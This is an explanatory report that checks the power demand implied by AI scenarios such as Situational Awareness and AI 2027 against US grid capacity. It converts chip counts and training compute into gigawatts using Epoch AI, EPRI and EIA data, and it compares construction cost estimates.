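# Electricity Demand in AI Scenarios: Checking Gigawatt-Scale Clusters Against the Power Supply

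## What a gigawatt-scale AI cluster is and how its power is measured

An AI cluster is a large group of specialized computer chips connected by a fast network so that they can all work on one job. The largest clusters need as much electricity as a city, and the industry describes their size in units of power, usually gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is one billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A 1 GW site draws about as much power as a million American homes, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of such sites.

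Two widely read accounts of where AI is heading describe clusters of about 1 GW to 100 GW. *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, came out in June 2024. It argues that AI systems could match human researchers within a few years and that the United States will build enormous clusters to get there. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo (also formerly of OpenAI), Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, came out in April 2025. It tells a mostly month-by-month story about a fictional American company whose AI systems take over more and more of its research.

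Most predictions in these scenarios are hard to test in advance because researchers have no agreed measure of how close a model is to outdoing the people who built it. Electricity demand is easier to check. Once a scenario specifies how much computing a company has in a given year, the chips' specifications determine the power it needs to within a fairly narrow margin, even if the scenario includes no power figure. This is the scenario's implied power. Anyone can compare it with existing power plants, transmission lines and equipment orders, which are hard to hide at gigawatt scale.

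### What the electricity is for

Most people associate big clusters with training, in which the chips process a vast body of text and other data and adjust the model as they go. Training a recent frontier model takes around 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to Ostrovsky (2026) in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide for Epoch AI. At the three developers that Epoch AI examined (OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai), the final training run took less than a quarter of the computing used for research and development. Experiments and abandoned models took much of the rest. Clusters also run finished models for users, which is called inference. According to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), inference likely uses more energy than training overall, but the evidence is thin because companies rarely publish how much training uses.

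It matters whether a scenario's gigawatts describe a cluster (the chips working on one job), a site (one campus) or a fleet (everything a company or country runs). Epoch AI counts buildings within about 10 kilometers of each other as one data center if they share an owner or operator, even if no network connects them. A company also does not necessarily use a whole site for one training run, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). A 1 GW campus is therefore weak evidence for a 1 GW training cluster.

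Electricity is nearly all that a running cluster consumes, and practically all of it becomes heat. The only other large input is water, at sites that cool by evaporation. A year of electricity costs far less than building the site, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts at about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power. A gigawatt running all year would cost $1.3 to $1.8 billion at the average American price of 15 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour shown in Ostrovsky's chart, and large customers usually pay less than the average. A company that can afford the chips can generally afford the electricity, but it may not be able to get a gigawatt delivered to one place by a certain date, so that is the constraint worth checking.

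### Power, energy and load factor

Power is the rate at which a site uses energy, measured in gigawatts (GW). The energy it uses over a period is measured in terawatt-hours (TWh). A site that draws 1 GW for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 TWh. Even the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) confuses power with energy in its explainer on electricity, which describes the watt as a measure of energy.

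To calculate a cluster's power from the energy a training run used, an auditor also has to know how long the run lasted. Our World in Data cites an Epoch AI estimate of 0.31 TWh for training Grok 4, a model xAI released in 2025. A 1 GW cluster would use that much energy in about 13 days, while a 100-megawatt (MW) cluster would take about 129 days.

Sites also draw less than their maximum most of the time. Load factor is average draw divided by maximum draw, and Epoch AI estimates it at 60–80% for AI data centers, because of idle time and maintenance. On that estimate, a 1 GW site uses 5.3 to 7.0 TWh a year. The grid connection has to handle the full gigawatt, but forecasts of annual consumption should use the average draw.

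### From the chip to the meter

A chip has a thermal design power (TDP), which is the most power its maker expects it to draw in sustained use. Adding up the TDPs of all the chips in a cluster gives well under half of what the site takes from the grid. Epoch AI breaks down the difference for a site with Nvidia's GB200 servers at peak operation:

- The servers draw 1.53 times as much as their AI chips alone, since they also hold ordinary processors, memory and internal links.
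- All the computing equipment together, with the network between servers and the management machines, draws 1.14 times as much as the servers. This is IT power.
- The whole site draws about 1.4 times its IT power, because of cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical equipment. This is facility power.

The factors multiply to 2.44. A site with 1 GW of facility power therefore has about 714 MW of IT power, of which 627 MW goes to the servers, including 410 MW for the AI chips. On these numbers, the other computing equipment uses slightly more power (about 305 MW) than cooling and losses combined (286 MW).

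Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power. Unless it has better evidence about a site, Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers, companies such as Google and Amazon that run many of their own data centers, and 1.4 for other operators. These are peak values, for the hour when everything runs at full capacity. Operators normally publish an annual average, which tends to be lower because cooling works hardest on hot days. Google's average for 2025 was 1.09. Epoch AI derived the 1.4 from two industry figures, 1.44 and 1.35, but the first is an annual average, so the true peak may be a little higher.

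Whether an author means IT power or facility power can affect the calculation more than almost anything else. If a scenario has a 100 GW cluster and the author means IT power, the site needs 120 to 140 GW. The extra 20 to 40 GW is between about one and nearly two times the combined facility power of the 99 AI data centers in Epoch AI's database, which is 20.4 GW (15.7 GW of IT power).

Companies seldom publish these quantities for their sites, so outsiders have to estimate them. If the number of chips is known, Epoch AI multiplies it by server power per chip and then by 1.14. Otherwise it counts the chillers and cooling towers in satellite photographs and works out how much heat they could remove. Air-quality permits also help because they list the backup generators. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six such estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled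 on 147 MW. It expects its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

### The H100-equivalent

Scenario authors often give computing capacity rather than power. Because chips differ so much in speed, they usually express capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), named after Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI calculates a chip's H100e by dividing its peak speed in 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which most frontier training runs use, by the H100's speed of 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second. Nvidia's data sheet lists twice that speed, assuming the hardware can skip half of the arithmetic. Most training jobs cannot do this, so Epoch AI halves the figure.

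A chip that is twice as fast as an H100 counts as two H100e but does not necessarily draw twice the power. Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI site in Memphis that Epoch AI ranks as the largest by IT power, has an estimated 1,475,000 H100e on 1,246 MW, or about 845 watts each. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI company Anthropic, has 818,000 H100e on 1,037 MW, or nearly 1,270 watts each. The same number of H100e can therefore need about 50% more power at one site than at another, depending on the chips, and newer chips tend to need less per H100e.

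### How big the American power system is

Large American power plants generated 4,429 TWh in 2025, according to preliminary data in EIA's *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States*. Enerdata, an energy research firm, reports this as a 2.8% rise, which implies about 4,310 TWh in 2024. The plants had a combined capacity of 1,281 GW at the end of 2025. Demand in the 48 contiguous states peaked that year at 759 GW on July 29, a record at the time, according to EIA's *U.S. electricity peak demand set new records twice in July*.

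Each of these numbers can serve as "the grid" when someone works out what share of it AI would take, and the answers are far apart. For a cluster that draws 100 GW around the clock:

| Measure of the grid | Size | Share taken by 100 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Generating capacity, end of 2025 | 1,281 GW | 7.8% |
| Peak demand, July 2025 | 759 GW | 13.2% |
| Average output, 2025 (4,429 TWh over 8,760 hours) | 506 GW | 19.8% |

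The capacity share is the smallest because most plants stand idle or run below their maximum for much of the year. In 2025 they produced about 39% of their maximum possible output. The peak share matters for reliability because grids run short in the hours of highest demand. The share of output suits fuel and annual forecasts, but calculating it requires a load factor. At a load factor of 70%, the same cluster would use about 613 TWh a year, or 14% of generation.

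Measures of electricity supply are easily confused. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives 30 GW as about 5% of American generation capacity, but the capacity figure in its footnote, around 500 GW, is average output. The correct share of capacity is 2.3%. EIA's forecast of 4,423 TWh of generation in 2027 covers only the electric power sector and leaves out the generators that factories and other businesses run for themselves. It looks like a slight fall when compared with a 2025 total that includes those generators, although EIA forecasts growth in both 2026 and 2027. Working back through the growth rates gives about 4,260 TWh for the power sector in 2025.

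National shares also don't show how large a cluster is relative to its local grid. Our World in Data reports that data centers of all kinds use about 5% of the electricity in the United States but more than a quarter in Virginia. EIA's *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record* (2026) reports that demand on the grid serving most of Texas, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), reached a record 91.1 GW on July 22, 2026. A single 100 GW site there would more than double that peak.

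### Plants, customers and firm capacity

A power plant and a data center connect to the grid in much the same way, but electricity flows out of the plant and into the data center. At the plant, transformers raise the generator's output to a high voltage for the transmission lines. At the data center, a nearby substation lowers the voltage from those lines, and cables carry the power to the buildings. Each needs permission from the grid operator or utility before it can connect, and often new lines or transformers. A data center may also have generators on its own side of the meter. The Abilene site was planned to start on its own gas turbines and add a grid connection as it grew. Most sites also keep diesel generators for outages. In the past these could usually supply the site's full draw, but at the largest AI data centers they increasingly cover only part of it.

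How much a new plant helps depends on when it can run. Its nameplate capacity is its maximum rated output. EIA's total of 1,281 GW uses a slightly stricter measure, net summer capacity, which allows for the effect of hot weather on generators. Firm capacity is the part that planners count on when supply is tight. A solar farm's firm capacity can be far below its nameplate capacity because it produces nothing at night. Large American solar plants generated 290 TWh in 2025 from a year-end capacity of about 151 GW, a little over a fifth of the theoretical maximum. Gas plants are more dependable, but they break down. S&P Global reported that during a heat wave on July 2–4, 2026, between 18.1 and 19.4 GW of plants were unexpectedly out of service in PJM, the grid that covers much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. The average on the ten highest-demand summer days of the previous three years was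 12.8 GW.

Planners therefore compare peak demand with firm capacity, and the surplus as a share of the peak is called the reserve margin. On paper, the country's 1,281 GW exceeds the 2025 peak by almost 70%, which would leave room for several clusters of 100 GW each. The regional assessments are much less reassuring. For the summer of 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, expected every region to have enough generation in normal conditions. But in extreme weather it saw a higher likelihood of tight supply in New England, the Northwest and the western part of the Texas grid, according to the *Summer Energy Market and Electric Reliability Assessment* (2026) from FERC, the federal regulator of interstate power markets.

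## Converting a scenario's computing into electricity

Scenario authors measure computing either in chips, usually H100e, or in the arithmetic operations (FLOP) of a training run. Aschenbrenner assumes about 1 kW per H100e, and Kokotajlo and colleagues use their own figures, so an auditor needs a conversion that doesn't depend on either.

### What the number counts

A figure of ten million H100e could refer to one training run, one campus, one company, one country or the world. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the largest known site, Colossus 2, at about 1.5 million H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.74 million across all its rented sites at the end of 2025. Nvidia had sold more than 13 million in total by then. Ten million is nearly seven times the size of the largest known site, but only about three quarters of Nvidia's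 sales up to that date.

If a scenario gives a world total, the auditor has to choose a share for the United States. Forecasters have often assumed half. The customs records behind Epoch AI's *AI chips* suggest that 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States since 2022.

Company totals also depend on what is counted. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and including those chips could increase OpenAI's fleet by up to a quarter. OpenAI put its capacity at 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 but did not make clear whether it meant IT or facility power. Epoch AI gives a 90% probability that it meant IT power, partly because 1.9 GW of facility power would imply surprisingly few chips, just over a million H100e.

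### From chips to facility power

If the scenario gives chips, the conversion is one multiplication:

facility power = number of chips × rated watts per chip × overhead

The overhead covers everything between the chip's rating and the site's meter, and most mistakes happen there. The H100 is rated at 700 W, but a common server with eight of them draws up to 10.2 kW, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that Epoch AI prepared for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that works with the power industry. That is 1,275 W per chip, or 1.82 times the rating. Adding the usual 14% for the network and management machines gives 1,453 W of IT power per chip, which becomes 1,744 W at the meter with a PUE of 1.2, or 2,035 W with a PUE of 1.4.

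Many people instead use one of two shortcuts. The first is 1.4 kW per H100, twice the chip's rated power. This is close to the IT figure, so cooling still has to be added. The second is 2.5 times the rated power, which already includes cooling. Epoch AI applied it to all the AI chips that the five largest makers had sold by the end of 2025, and estimated that they would draw about 30 GW worldwide if every chip ran at full power at once.

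| Calculation for one H100 | Watts | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| 700 × PUE of 1.2 | 840 | Nothing useful: it leaves out the servers and network |
| 700 × 1.82 | 1,275 | Server power |
| 700 × 2 | 1,400 | Roughly IT power |
| 700 × 1.82 × 1.14 | 1,453 | IT power |
| 700 × 1.82 × 1.14 × PUE of 1.2 | 1,744 | Facility power |
| 700 × 2.5 | 1,750 | Facility power |
| 700 × 2.5 × PUE of 1.4 | 2,450 | Nothing useful: it counts cooling twice |

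The number 1.14 is easy to misread because it has different meanings in two formulas. In the calculation above, it is the allowance for network equipment. In Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the notes to a dataset of GPU clusters, it is the average PUE of AI facilities in 2023. Both formulas multiply 700 W by 1.82 and 1.14 to get about 1,450 W, but the first result is IT power and the second is meant to be facility power. The dataset's formula underestimates facility power because it has no separate allowance for the network outside the servers.

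The right PUE also depends on what the calculation is for. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates an average of 1.145 for American facilities with AI equipment in 2024 and 1.136 in 2030. These are annual averages, so they suit energy forecasts but not sizing a grid connection.

Overheads also vary by chip generation. Servers in Nvidia's GB200 systems draw 1.53 times their chips' rating, compared with 1.82 for the H100, so the factor of 2.5 fits the GB200 at a PUE of about 1.4 but the H100 only at 1.2. A GB200 chip needs 2,090 W of IT power and counts as 2.53 H100e, or 826 W per H100e. Multiplying a future fleet's H100e by the 1,453 W of an actual H100 will therefore overstate its power by three quarters or more.

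### From training compute to power

Some authors give only the size of a training run. The power then depends on how long the run lasts and how much useful arithmetic the site gets out of each watt:

power = training FLOP ÷ (run length in seconds × achieved FLOP per second per watt)

Achieved efficiency is much lower than a chip's specifications imply. The H100's specifications allow 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per second per watt in 16-bit arithmetic for the chip's own power alone, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Counting all 1,700 W of facility power per chip lowers this to about 5.8 × 10^11. Large training runs also reach only 30–40% of their chips' theoretical speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 35%, the figure is 2.0 × 10^11, a seventh of the specified one.

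Meta's Llama 3.1 405B makes a fair test, since its hardware is known. The run took 4 × 10^25 FLOP over 72 days, and the formula gives 32 MW. Epoch AI worked from the chips instead, 16,000 H100s at 1,700 W each, and got 27 MW. The two agree if the run reached 41% of peak speed. (EPRI gives the run 90 days, which would bring the formula down to about 25 MW.)

In the same 2024 study, Epoch AI projected that the largest training run in 2030 would take 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 5,000 times as much as Llama's. It also expected chips to be four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double the work per watt, and runs to last three times as long. Together these would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's 27 MW, or roughly 6 GW.

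### The EPRI and Epoch AI forecast

*Scaling Intelligence*, published in August 2025, turns that kind of reasoning into a forecast of the largest single run's peak power. Between 2018 and 2025 the computing in frontier training runs grew about 4.2 times a year, but their power grew only about 2.2 times a year. Better chips and longer runs absorbed the rest:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

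With rounded historical rates this is 4 ÷ (1.4 × 1.26), or 2.27, close to the measured trend. For the years to 2030 EPRI uses these rates:

- Compute keeps growing 4.2 times a year, with a range of 3.6 to 4.9. The rate had held since 2018 through several changes in how developers build models, and spending was still rising.
- Efficiency improves by 33% to 52% a year. The 33% is the average of 26%, from 47 chips released between 2010 and 2023, and 40%, from nine widely used recent ones. The 52% adds a one-time doubling, spread over five years, from the switch to 8-bit training.
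- Run length grows by 10% to 20% a year, down from 26% to 50%. Many runs already last about 100 days, and a developer whose run drags on for over a year will lose to a competitor who starts later with better chips and algorithms.

If efficiency and run length increase slowly, power grows by a factor of 4.2 ÷ (1.33 × 1.1), or 2.9, a year. If both increase quickly, the factor is 2.3. Epoch AI drew random values from all three ranges and got a median of 2.6, with 2.2 and 2.9 as the 10th and 90th percentiles.

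Over five years, growth of 2.2 times a year multiplies the starting power by 52, and growth of 2.9 times a year multiplies it by 205. The main text starts from "around 100 MW" in early 2025, which would give 5 to 21 GW. But the appendix puts the fitted trendline at about 80 MW, which reproduces the published range of 4–16 GW. The median growth rate gives 9.5 GW. xAI trained Grok 3 on a cluster of about 150 MW, already well above the trendline.

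The forecast grows faster than history mainly because it assumes that training runs will stop lengthening so quickly, which is its weakest assumption. A developer who can't extend a run may build a bigger cluster, as the forecast assumes, or may settle for less compute. EPRI acknowledges the problem and offers the historical rate of 2.2 times a year as a more cautious alternative. Its appendix gives a still lower rate of 1.95 times a year, based on direct measurements of the power of leading AI supercomputers. Growth at that rate from 80 MW would reach only 2.3 GW by 2030, although the data include some machines built for science. The forecast does not model the power supply, and the white paper leaves open whether a 10 GW run is feasible by 2030.

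Newer estimates have moved two of the three inputs, compute and run length:

| Growth per year | EPRI's assumption | Later figure from Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2× | 5× since 2020 (range 4–6×) |
| Hardware efficiency | 1.33–1.52× | About 1.4× for leading chips |
| Run length | 1.1–1.2× | 1.4×, up to a limit of about 9 months |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's dashboard of November 2026, and the range comes from its list of key findings. The efficiency figure has held up. The GB200 came about two years after the H100 and provides 76% more H100e per watt of IT power, a gain of 33% a year. Part of that gain came from smaller server overhead, which EPRI had not counted on. But Epoch AI believes most frontier runs have already switched to 8-bit training, so the doubling from that switch is no longer available for the rest of the decade.

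The revised limit on run length has affected the estimate most. Epoch AI now puts the longest sensible training run at about 9 months, down from 14 or 15, and expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027, give or take two years. Until then, the updated rates imply power growth of 5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.4), or 2.6 times a year, the same as EPRI's median. Once runs stop lengthening, one factor of 1.4 drops out, and power would have to grow 3.6 times a year to keep compute on trend.

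Chip supply may not allow that. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of only 2.5 a year. Training compute has grown faster because runs got longer and leading developers took a growing share of the chips. Most AI computing power probably still goes to others, but the top companies may capture a much larger share within a few years, according to Epoch AI, and total production would then limit their growth more directly. If runs stopped getting longer and the leading developers' share stopped growing, training compute would grow by a factor of 2.5 a year and its power draw by a factor of about 1.8.

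Extending the 80 MW trendline to early 2027 at 2.6 times a year, then for three more years at 1.8 or 3.6 times a year, puts the largest run at 3 to 24 GW in early 2030. The newer data have widened EPRI's range at both ends. Observed growth is closer to the lower rate. Ostrovsky reports that the power of frontier runs has roughly doubled each year and could reach 10 GW by the end of the decade. The record for the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, a growth rate of 2.3 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

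### Ten million H100e, worked through

Suppose a scenario gives a company 10 million H100e at the end of 2027 but no power figure. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's mix of Nvidia chips delivered about 945 H100e per megawatt of IT power, so 10 million would have needed 10.6 GW. A fast-growing fleet consists mostly of recent chips, so its average efficiency improves at about the same rate as theirs. Two years of 33% annual improvement reduce the IT power to 6.0 GW. With a PUE of 1.3, halfway between Epoch AI's two defaults, the facility power is 7.8 GW.

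Now suppose that the company uses all of it for one training run, lasting 120 days at 35% of peak speed. That run would take 7.2 × 10^28 FLOP, about 180 times as much as Grok 3. If the author had given only this FLOP figure, the auditor would have had to guess the run length and the achieved speed as well. Changing one assumption at a time, and keeping the size of the run fixed, gives:

| Assumption changed | Facility power |
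|---|---|
| None | 7.8 GW |
| Efficiency improves 40% a year | 7.0 GW |
| Efficiency improves 26% a year | 8.7 GW |
| No improvement after 2025 | 13.8 GW |
| PUE of 1.2 | 7.2 GW |
| PUE of 1.4 | 8.4 GW |
| Chips reach 40% of peak speed | 6.8 GW |
| Chips reach 30% of peak speed | 9.1 GW |
| Run lasts 90 days | 10.4 GW |
| Run lasts 270 days | 3.5 GW |

Run length has by far the largest effect on the power estimate, but only when the scenario specifies the FLOP. If it specifies the number of chips, run length and achieved speed don't affect the estimate, and the plausible combinations of efficiency and PUE (26% with 1.4, 40% with 1.2) give 6.5 to 9.3 GW. If it specifies only the FLOP, the range of run lengths widens this to 2.9 to 12.4 GW. A chip count is therefore a much better basis for an audit than a training-compute figure, and an auditor who has both should start from the chips.

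The date matters as much as any of these assumptions. Ten million H100e would draw 13.8 GW with the chips of late 2025 and, if efficiency keeps improving by 33% a year, about 3.3 GW with those of late 2030. Converting a scenario's computing into electricity therefore requires a year as well as the number of H100e.

A scenario's budget is a check on its power estimate. At Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, a 7.8 GW fleet would cost about $230 billion. If the company spends far less than that, either the scenario's chip assumptions or its budget is wrong.

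### Training, experiments and serving users

The final training run may be the only job that needs all its chips in one connected cluster. Its chips work on the same model and must repeatedly combine their updates, so delays between them slow the whole run. Experiments are separate jobs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists among them trial runs at various scales, synthetic data generation and the training of models that are never released. A company can run these wherever it has room, and it can send each user's request to any site with a copy of the model.

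The split of power among the three uses is uncertain. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that it was roughly equal. Press reports put OpenAI's projected spending for 2024 at $3 billion for training, $2 billion for serving users and $1 billion for research. Smith and colleagues expect training of all kinds to fall from about 35% of AI servers' power in 2024 to 20% in 2030 as use grows. However, a developer can concentrate its chips for a few months at the start of a large run. Epoch AI guessed in 2024 that the largest company might hold a third of the country's AI capacity and use up to 80% of that share for one run, or 26% of the national total.

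If the 7.8 GW in the example powers one company's fleet and the company splits it into equal thirds, the largest connected cluster draws 2.6 GW. If the company instead concentrates 80% of the fleet on one run, that cluster draws 6.2 GW. If the 10 million H100e are the whole country's total, the largest run draws about 2 GW.

A connected cluster can also span several campuses. Google has trained its Gemini models across data centers in more than one metropolitan area, and Epoch AI has outlined a 10 GW training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Epoch AI still expects developers to build multi-gigawatt campuses first, because connecting distant sites makes training less efficient and requires a lot of new fiber.

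The split between training and inference affects annual energy use more than peak power. Smith and colleagues assume that training servers are busy 80% of the time on average, while inference servers, which answer users, are busy only 20% of the time because they have to be ready for the busiest hour. They also assume that idle servers draw a fifth of their rated power. If busy servers drew their full rated power, training servers would average 84% of it and inference servers 36%. Both utilization figures are based mostly on what industry experts told them, and one of their alternative cases raises inference utilization and idle power to 30% each.

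H100e are also a poor measure of how many users a fleet can serve, because they are based on 8-bit arithmetic speed, and serving also depends heavily on memory and on links between chips. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. An author who uses an old ratio of workers to chips to convert a number of AI workers into H100e, and then into gigawatts, could therefore overstate the power considerably.

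### Why better chips may leave the power unchanged

Every efficiency gain in the worked example lowered the power because the example held the computing fixed, which companies seldom do. A company with a fixed budget buys as many chips as it can afford, so the budget determines the power. EPRI noted that computing per watt was improving by about 40% a year and computing per dollar by about 30%, so a dollar of chips would draw roughly the same power each year. According to Epoch AI, computing per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023. If computing per watt still improved by 40%, watts per dollar would rise by about 6% a year.

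A company short of power behaves similarly. If the company in the example has secured 7.8 GW and its chips improve by 40% a year rather than 33%, it will most likely still fill the site, with 11.1 million H100e. It will most likely also use all its power if its algorithms improve. In early 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek attracted attention for training models with around a tenth of the computing used for similar American models, but every large American cloud company still announced substantial increases in AI investment for that year.

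However, a larger training run needs more data, a larger model and more preliminary experiments, and a new chip may not let developers prepare these any faster. EPRI suggests this may be why training compute has grown so steadily through large changes in hardware. If so, a sudden jump in efficiency would reduce the power of the next run. It would reduce the power of the rest of a company's fleet much less, because experiments and users can use whatever computing becomes available. An efficiency discount is therefore safe when a scenario fixes the H100e, but doubtful when it fixes the spending or the gigawatts.

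## The power figures in Situational Awareness

The figure of a 100 GW training cluster comes from one chapter of Aschenbrenner's essays, *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, from Situational Awareness. He reached it by extending a single trend. By his estimate, the computing behind the largest training runs was growing by half an order of magnitude a year, which is a factor of about 3.2 a year, or ten every two years. He started from the cluster that trained GPT-4, the OpenAI model that finished training in August 2022, and worked out how many chips, how much money and how much power each tenfold step would take:

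| Year | Chips (H100e) | Cost | Power | His comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 10,000 average homes |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | the Hoover Dam or a large nuclear reactor |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | a small or medium US state |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | over 20% of US electricity production |

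The 2022 row is based on public estimates that OpenAI used about 25,000 A100s, the Nvidia chips that came before the H100. An H100 is two to three times as fast, so 25,000 A100s equal roughly 10,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Aschenbrenner priced them in two ways. Renting 25,000 A100s at $1 an hour for two to three years costs $440 to $660 million. Buying 10,000 H100s at $25,000 each costs $250 million, and since chips are about half the cost of a cluster, the whole cluster costs about $500 million. The $100 million often quoted for GPT-4 covers only a few months' rent. Aschenbrenner used the cost of the whole cluster because nobody can rent one of the largest in the world for just three months, and the developer also needs it for experiments and failed runs.

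*Situational Awareness* starts from an estimate of 1,400 W per H100 by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. It allows for some efficiency gains and uses a round 1 kW per H100-equivalent (H100e) in every row. The power column is therefore the chip count multiplied by 1 kW, so any error in that figure causes a proportional error in the gigawatts.

The last comparison assumes that the cluster runs at full power all year. It would then use 876 TWh, or 20.6% of the 4,250 TWh that *Situational Awareness* uses for annual US production. At a realistic load factor, the share would be 12–16%.

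### All the AI in the world

The same chapter has another table, on total AI investment worldwide. Readers easily confuse it with the cluster table because a fifth of US electricity appears in both. That figure is the demand of one training cluster in 2030 in the cluster table, but of all AI in 2028 in the worldwide table.

Aschenbrenner estimated that companies would invest $100 to $200 billion in AI in 2024. Nvidia's data center sales were heading for $100 billion a year, other companies also made AI chips, and close to half of data center spending went on things other than chips. He then assumed that investment would double each year, more slowly than the largest cluster grows. The average power below is a conversion of his percentages, taking 4,250 TWh a year as 485 GW:

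| Year | Annual investment | Chips shipped (H100e) | Share of US electricity | Average power | Share of TSMC's 2024 leading-edge output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | 5–10 million | 1–2% | 5–10 GW | 5–10% |
| 2026 | $500 billion | tens of millions | 5% | 24 GW | 25% |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | about 100 million | 20% | 97 GW | 100% |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | many hundreds of millions | 100% | 485 GW | 400% |

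Aschenbrenner expected power to run short before chips did, because AI chips run almost nonstop near full power, while phones, which took nearly half of leading-edge chip production, sit idle most of the day.

Situational Awareness says in a footnote that much of the computing will be in other countries and that it uses US production only to give a sense of scale, so the 100% in the last row does not mean that AI would use all of America's electricity. If 50% to 72% of the computing were in the United States, the range from the previous section, AI there would need 49 to 70 GW in 2028 and 240 to 350 GW in 2030.

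The table's electricity shares count only the chips shipped in each year, since at 1 kW each, 5 to 10 million chips draw 5 to 10 GW and 100 million draw 100 GW. Chips from earlier years would still be running. If shipments grow smoothly between the table's rows, the world would have about 890 million H100e by the end of 2030, nearly twice that year's shipments. But the newest chips would draw far less than 1 kW per H100e. If each year's chips are 33% more efficient than the last, the rate used in the previous section, the whole fleet would draw about 410 GW. On these assumptions, Aschenbrenner's two simplifications, leaving out older chips and assuming 1 kW for every H100e, largely cancel out, and his 485 GW is a little under a fifth too high.

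The largest cluster's share of the power in the world table rises from about 4% in 2026 to 10% in 2028 and 21% in 2030. Aschenbrenner attributed this growth to AI consolidating into a few leading labs, which would put a growing part of the world's chips into their largest clusters. Epoch AI's guess that the largest run might take 26% of national capacity is of the same order.

### Whether the chips, dollars and gigawatts agree

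Aschenbrenner assumed that chips would get cheaper but not more energy-efficient. In his projection, computing per dollar improves by about 35% a year, which cuts the cost of a 100-million-chip cluster from $5 trillion at 2024 prices to about $830 billion in 2030, close to his figure of $1 trillion. Power stays at 1 kW per H100-equivalent. In his cluster table, a gigawatt of capacity therefore costs $50 billion in 2022 and $10 billion in 2030.

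He treated the two differently because he thought that chip designers had nearly exhausted the gains from specializing in AI and from lower-precision arithmetic, and that manufacturing was improving slowly. But efficiency has kept improving by about a third a year. His figure of 1 kW per H100-equivalent (H100e) was too low for 2024, when 100,000 H100s needed about 190 MW at the meter, counting servers, network and a PUE of 1.3. It is about right for the end of 2026 and increasingly too high after that. At the end of 2028, 10 million H100e would need 5.9 GW, and at the end of 2030, 100 million would need 33 GW.

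The chip counts in *Situational Awareness* look sounder than its power figures. EPRI's historical rates imply that clusters grew by a factor of about 3.2 a year, which matches the paper's trend, but that their power grew by a factor of only about 2.3 a year. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than seven.

Current construction costs give an independent check on the trillion dollars. Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt dates from November 2025, and most newer estimates are higher. In June 2026, Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimated $47.3 billion per gigawatt for a site with Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems, up from $40.5 billion for the previous generation. 卜 reports this estimate in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, on a Chinese financial news site. The chairman of Foxconn, which builds servers for Nvidia, put the cost at up to $47 billion, according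 to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. This is probably the same estimate, since both assume 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each.

In October, Bernstein gave a lower range of $34.6 to $39.5 billion, depending on the chip, with Vera Rubin again the most expensive, according to Eastmoney's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026). That month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a figure of about $50 billion, including the site, electricity supply and cooling, according to EconoTimes' *Huang Says Telecom Infrastructure Could Support Distributed AI Networks* (2026).

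| Basis | Cost per GW | What $1 trillion buys | Cost of 100 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster table, 2030 | $10 billion | 100 GW | $1 trillion |
| World table, 2026–2030 | $16–21 billion | 48–61 GW | $1.6–2.1 trillion |
| A 150 MW cluster for $4 billion, 2024 | $27 billion | 37 GW | $2.7 trillion |
| Epoch AI, November 2025 | $30 billion | 33 GW | $3 trillion |
| Bernstein, October 2026 | $35–40 billion | 25–29 GW | $3.5–4 trillion |
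| Bernstein, June 2026 | $47 billion | 21 GW | $4.7 trillion |
| Huang, October 2026 | $50 billion | 20 GW | $5 trillion |

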